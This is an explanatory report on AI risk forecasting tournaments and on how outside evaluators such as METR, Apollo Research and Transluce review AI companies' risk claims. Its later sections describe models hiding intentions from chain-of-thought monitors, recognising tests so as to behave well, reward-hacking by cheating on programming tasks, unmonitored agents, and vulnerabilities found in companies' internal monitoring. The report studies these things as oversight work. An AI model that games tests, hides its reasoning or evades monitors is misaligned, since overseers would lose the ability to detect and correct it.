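Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence resulted from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to react to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI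 had released in March. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, though a few people still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The sceptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theories about AI deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants argued that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to make very capable systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, and that competition would make companies careless.

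*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may choose to learn about it. FRI's sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their views, which is some evidence for the second explanation. But FRI had picked people who had already spent months in a tournament without being persuaded, so others might have changed their views more.

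### The search for a crux

FRI also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

A good crux has to be both informative and uncertain. For instance, both camps would worry more if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. But the sceptics put the chance of this by 2030 at about 0.2%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

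The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

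| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Combining the two gives about 22%. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore

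0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

The best crux in the study would thus narrow the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one point on average, or roughly 5%. This narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators do not find the abilities and Yael becomes a little less worried. If evaluators did find them, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's forecast would hardly change.

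Blake was less responsive than most sceptics. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but thought the finding had only a 1% chance of happening. Any sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because those cases alone would bring the present estimate above 0.1%.

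The two camps mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in controlling AI systems, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Each camp's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. This may be deference, but it may also be a reasonable guess that careful thinkers would change their minds only after learning something important.

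The camps agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

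The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. Neither is a claim about AI that an experiment could soon test, which may be why eight weeks of argument achieved so little.

Many sceptics still considered the risk alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of most people dying and a 25% chance were both "too damn high". So for some decisions, the disagreement over probabilities may matter less than it seems. It matters more for precautions that would be worth taking if the risk were 20% but not if it were 0.12%.

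### The forecasts that have come due

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 detailed questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

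| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median specialist had expected it in 2030. AI first won gold in 2025. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 contest, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

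The superforecasters had excellent records and spent months on the problem, but they guessed too low, whereas Team B, also made up of outsiders, had mostly guessed too high. An organisation that adds outsiders to a panel therefore cannot assume that they will raise its estimates, or that changing the estimates in either direction will make them more accurate.

The specialists were wrong in the same direction as the superforecasters, but by less. On each of the four milestones, they gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the milestones were independent, multiplying the four ratios would make the combined results about 65 times as probable under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about three, which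 is modest evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists overestimated progress in green technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the specialists by more. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

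Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Even the medians did not clearly beat the assumption that trends would continue. An organisation that wants short-range forecasts should at least compare its expensive panel's forecasts with a simple extrapolation of past data.

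### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Later panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also tended to expect slower AI progress than occurred. In forecasts FRI published in July 2025, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters had expected AI to reach one important level of ability in biology around 2030. AI had already reached that level in early 2025.

That year FRI also began a regular survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the experts expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies claimed. In April and May 2026, FRI asked participants how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median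 answers as 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the median forecasts for the end of the year.

Not every group's forecasts have been too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Those forecasts covered a single year, so an error about the pace of progress had less time to grow.

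Superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's eventual effect on society between mid-2025 and spring 2026, by about twice as much as the experts did. They once lagged behind the experts, but they now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Regular scoring may have contributed to these changes, though the survey cannot separate its effect from that of the news.

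Most readers see a summary of such a panel's forecasts, which can introduce errors that the forecasters did not make. One question in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people could not answer "none of these". Another critic noticed that FRI had asked people to predict how a future panel would judge the three scenarios, but had presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ, because someone might feel sure how fast AI will advance and still expect the panel to split 60–40 over which description fits. FRI corrected its presentation, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* records.

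Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) raised a similar complaint about another wave of the survey. It argued that FRI's summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about how soon AI would beat them at forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but readers can check its claim by comparing the summary with the report.

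### From capability to catastrophe

The specialists' better scores on AI progress do not show that they are also closer to the truth about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accurate forecasters held particular views about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because there were only 38 questions and many were about other subjects.

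There is also a reason to expect little connection between AI benchmarks and forecasts of catastrophe. A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that very powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then destroys or permanently cripples humanity. In the adversarial collaboration, both camps put the chance of such AI arriving at about 90%. If catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' 0.12% implies a chance of roughly 0.13% once it exists, and the concerned participants' 20% implies roughly 23%. Certainty that powerful AI was coming would therefore have raised the sceptics' estimate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Benchmarks of mathematics and reading do not test whether an AI system would want to harm people, whether it could kill everyone, or whether governments would stop it.

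The date when human-level AI arrives matters because earlier arrival leaves more dangerous years before 2100. After the 2022 tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. In 2022 the superforecasters had given such AI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. By 2026, superforecasters on the newer panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that human-level AI existed, with a median date of 2047 if so. The definitions and some of the people differ, but by the superforecasters' own reasoning, their 2022 estimate of extinction should rise severalfold, though raising it to the concerned camp's level would need some further argument.

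More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The central disagreement will be much harder to score, partly because a catastrophe may leave nobody to do it. The sceptics' final median implied a 99.88% chance that the century would end without a catastrophe, and the concerned group's implied 80%, so even that outcome would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25.

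The question about METR offers an earlier test, but a "no" in 2030 would be reassuring only if evaluators had enough access to the leading models to find such abilities.

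## Who reviews AI companies' risk claims, and on what terms?

Evaluators' access to the leading models depends mostly on agreements they negotiate with the companies that build them. Since late 2025 these agreements have become more generous. Some evaluators now work inside the companies, and some can publish without a company's approval. But none of the reviewers in the table below can stop a company from training, using or releasing a model.

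Besides METR, the reviewers include Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that examines models' internal workings. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | What may the reviewer see? | Who pays? | Who may redact or delay? | May the reviewer publish? |
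|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and red teaming that a company commissions (OpenAI's 2025 terms) | The company | Early and near-final models, sometimes without safeguards | The company offers payment; some decline | The company | Only with the company's written approval |
| Government testing | The government runs the institute; the company agrees to give access | Early and near-final models | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | Sometimes; companies also summarise results |
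| External review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic, with approval from a separate trust | A nearly complete report and some supporting material | METR's donors, when METR is the reviewer | Anthropic redacts the public version of its report | Yes |
| METR's assessment of four companies | METR ran it with companies that agreed to take part | Each company's best internal model and private information | METR's donors | Each company, for its own information | Yes, but a company could withdraw first |
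| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | METR relies on donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic, within set categories | Yes |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Anthropic | Less than METR | Accenture and Anthropic are both investing in their joint work | Anthropic | Within tighter limits than METR |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and tests | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI | Yes, with restrictions |

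### Testing a model before its release

In the most familiar arrangement, a company asks outsiders to test a model shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its models. Outside testers of o3, released in April 2025, received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

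Commissioned testers red-team models and also measure what they can do. OpenAI has also asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a model that would answer any request, and to score how much its advice would help a novice. Apollo Research still does commissioned tests, and its *Scheming research* lists one from July 2026 that examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

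OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with external testers. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything. OpenAI reviewed their drafts for accuracy as well as confidentiality. One excerpt defines confidential information to include the testers' own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI offered to pay all the testers and said that payment never depended on the results.

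Some testers could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. This can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. But testers with access only to the model learn little about the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do serious damage inside the company long before its release, and that much of the risk depends on how well staff monitor the model and respond to warning signs. A test of the final version comes too late to prevent that early damage and cannot show how well staff do this work.

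The UK and US institutes test models under formally voluntary agreements. Their staff are public employees, and they can draw on their governments' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But neither can block a release by itself, so a government that disliked the results would have to use another power, such as export controls.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together during those two months. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and private information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a separate private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose, METR wrote a public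 report on all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could still limit what readers learned in other ways. Each company could redact or anonymise its private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether any did. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave, so a silent exit could make the industry look safer than it was.

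METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that repeated assessments of whole companies are much more promising than tests of one model at its release for judging the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Company-wide assessments can cover models the public has never used and the precautions around them. METR tentatively plans another assessment in late 2026.

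### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms.

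EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, so they limit its redactions only as far as it interprets them narrowly.

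Anthropic compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has given METR.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report published on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could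 not discuss. Readers could therefore see how much was missing but could not check whether METR had interpreted the missing evidence correctly.

A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The US senators who investigated Team B were in a better position because they could conduct a classified study and then publish a summary.

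Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. These evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, and the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

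### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November offer less. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The next table draws on the companies' own descriptions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

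| Assessor | Subject | Work and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring may follow |
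| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, using models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

All four work within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence behind the finding. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

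Transluce has published the most complete review terms. OpenAI approves the staff who will work on site and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly.

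Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, so the public report could not reveal whether an internal model behaved worse than the released ones. The committee will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, so Transluce can at least warn people with the power to act.

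Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system records. This would apply if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but also gives it some control over whether Apollo can publish embarrassing facts that staff know but that are not in the records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

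OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk freely to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

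The right to publish these conditions is new. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement. In the contract excerpts from 2025, the terms were confidential unless OpenAI chose to release them.

### What laws and pledges require

The EU has gone further than California or New York in asking for outside evaluation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for large-scale risks. They can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, they must allow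 for the extra uncertainty. Companies send the evaluators' reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may never see them.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use stronger powers under the Act. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model. Commission-appointed experts would have legal backing that METR and Apollo Research lack, but the Commission would still make the decision.

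California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what they removed. As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

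Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which American companies jointly promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's own promise. The separate promises of employee-like access go considerably further than the accord, because a company could partner with evaluators while giving them very little access.

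### Judging an argument or making a separate assessment

A reviewer can judge a company's argument about a risk, or can gather evidence and reach a separate conclusion. External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports judge the company's argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, deals with Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR summarised Anthropic's case and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR some private material for the review.

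Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic requires external reviews only in certain circumstances, and that its risk reports do not automatically block a release. The company's board and the separate trust must also approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to existing risk.

OpenAI calls its version a methodology review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter, OpenAI tried to retrain it to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. It then asked outsiders to check its methods and results, because few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and skills to repeat the work. OpenAI changed its procedure after the review, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why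 it had rejected others. Readers could compare the criticism with OpenAI's response, much as readers of the 1976 estimates were supposed to compare the two teams' written comments.

A review can find flaws in a company's argument without establishing the actual risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of serious sabotage by its AI agents at 0.1%, based on a 2% chance that an agent will attempt sabotage and a 5% chance that an attempt will get past its monitors. A reviewer finds that the tests behind the 2% figure are weak and that the evidence is consistent with any figure up to 50%. The risk could then be as high as 2.5%. The company's report does not support its 0.1% estimate, although that estimate may still be correct.

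A separate assessor studies how the company uses its agents and discovers that a tenth of them run on a system with no monitors. If an attempt is equally likely to come from any agent, the chance that it will succeed is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

The risk is then 2% of 0.145, or 0.29%, almost three times the company's estimate, even if the 2% figure is correct. A reviewer with only the company's report could not have found this unless the report mentioned the unmonitored system.

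METR's study of four companies was a separate assessment. METR chose its own questions, ran its own tests and organised the evidence by whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, a framework much like the US Army's questions about deception. Its work inside Anthropic is closer to competitive analysis, because METR can see much of the evidence that Anthropic's own risk teams use. To match competitive analysis fully, METR and Anthropic would also have to answer the same question separately, exchange drafts and comment on each other's work in writing.

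OpenAI's pilots mix the two approaches. Transluce will mostly judge the quality of OpenAI's tests but can also run some of its own. METR will look for misbehaviour that those tests may have missed. Apollo Research will gather evidence on four claims, one of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. All four claims are reassuring, whereas Team B had to find out whether someone could make a good case for alarm. But Apollo is free to conclude that a claim is false or that it could not assess the claim, and it has promised to report the questions it could not answer.

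Both approaches are difficult when the company's claims are vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A reviewer can ask the company to state a vague argument more precisely. A separate assessor can work without the company's argument, but still has to choose a method that other researchers may reject.

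## What have outside reviews of AI risk found and changed?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, along with a separate assessment of how fast the company's models were improving. The table lists the four reviews that dealt with sabotage and automated research. In all four, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it disputed much of Anthropic's reasoning.

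| Published | Subject | Did METR accept the conclusion? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | A model might hide bad intentions without writing anything suspicious |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | A model may behave well because it recognises a test |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Yes, but on other evidence | A small staff survey could not support the argument |
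| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of mid-July 2026 | Yes | Anthropic may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In its pilot report of summer 2025, Anthropic assessed Opus 4's "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company described nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It argued that all nine were unlikely because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

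METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected mainly to Anthropic's assumption that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception in its chain of thought, where monitors could read it. METR thought training might teach a model not to write such things down. The model could then recognise a test or conceal a goal without showing it in its chain of thought. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited.

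METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had sent the company a checklist of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought. A model trained that way may learn to hide its intentions instead of giving them up. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem. This is the clearest example in the series of an outsider's question changing what the company believed about its own model.

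METR could check few of Anthropic's other answers. It had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with many of the objections between the two versions. The drop is only a rough measure of improvement, because METR also added new issues. A company can also answer an objection by narrowing a claim, which makes its report more accurate but does not make its models safer.

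Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts this conclusion but questions the tests behind it. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring the model's capabilities, METR's staff found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though they had not run or checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more than 10% of the time. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than planning a catastrophe, but it suggested that the assessment might have missed other things too.

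METR also expected the model to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial. Suppose tests would catch a badly behaved model 90% of the time when it mistook them for real work, but never when it recognised them. If it recognised 80% of the tests, they would catch it only 18% of the time overall.

Anthropic privately told METR that there were problems with the method of one set of experiments, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the rest of the report.

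METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because, by March, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence from outside the report, but nobody has it when a company is deciding whether to release a model. Outsiders may never have it for a model that only the company's own staff use.

Anthropic revised this report as well, and METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. Among other things, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it, and that red teams attack the monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks doing something similar and by late March had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another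 AI safety organisation, reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. Engineers can fix a specific vulnerability, but it is much harder to know what to do about the objection that a model might be hiding something.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also considered whether its models could automate research, which might speed up the development of AI or weapons beyond anyone's ability to respond. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to doing all the work of a researcher. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the crucial question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, even with modest improvements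 to its tools.

Five of them had at first given more alarming answers. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it recommended reading the original version.

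The survey's design affected every answer, not just the one that was miscounted. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

The follow-up could also have biased the result, even if nobody felt pressed to change their mind. Suppose that 3 of the 16 believed the model met the threshold and 13 did not. One of the 3 misreads the question and answers no, and 3 of the 13 misread it and answer yes, which gives five yes answers. If the company talks only to those five, it corrects the three mistaken yes answers but misses the mistaken no, so it reports that two people believe the model met the threshold when three do. METR saw only summaries of the real conversations. These gave it no reason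 to think Anthropic had pushed hard, but it thought people might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

The wording may have nudged people in the same direction. Employees read in the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs on whether the model had reached a higher level of danger, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had also found in its own experiments that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. Redwood Research suggested in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a third party should survey or interview the staff instead.

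METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The estimate could be right even though the argument for it was wrong, as with the dam engineers whose two errors cancelled out.

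METR's most far-sighted criticism concerned Anthropic's choice to ask whether AI could replace researchers completely. METR pointed out that progress could accelerate dramatically well before then, for instance if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. Six months later, this possibility was the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

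Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. The company had also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

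METR reviewed the automated research part of the report in much more depth than the misalignment part. For automated research, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. For misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight".

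Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews, examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment therefore relied on the company's records and staff, not on new tests of those models.

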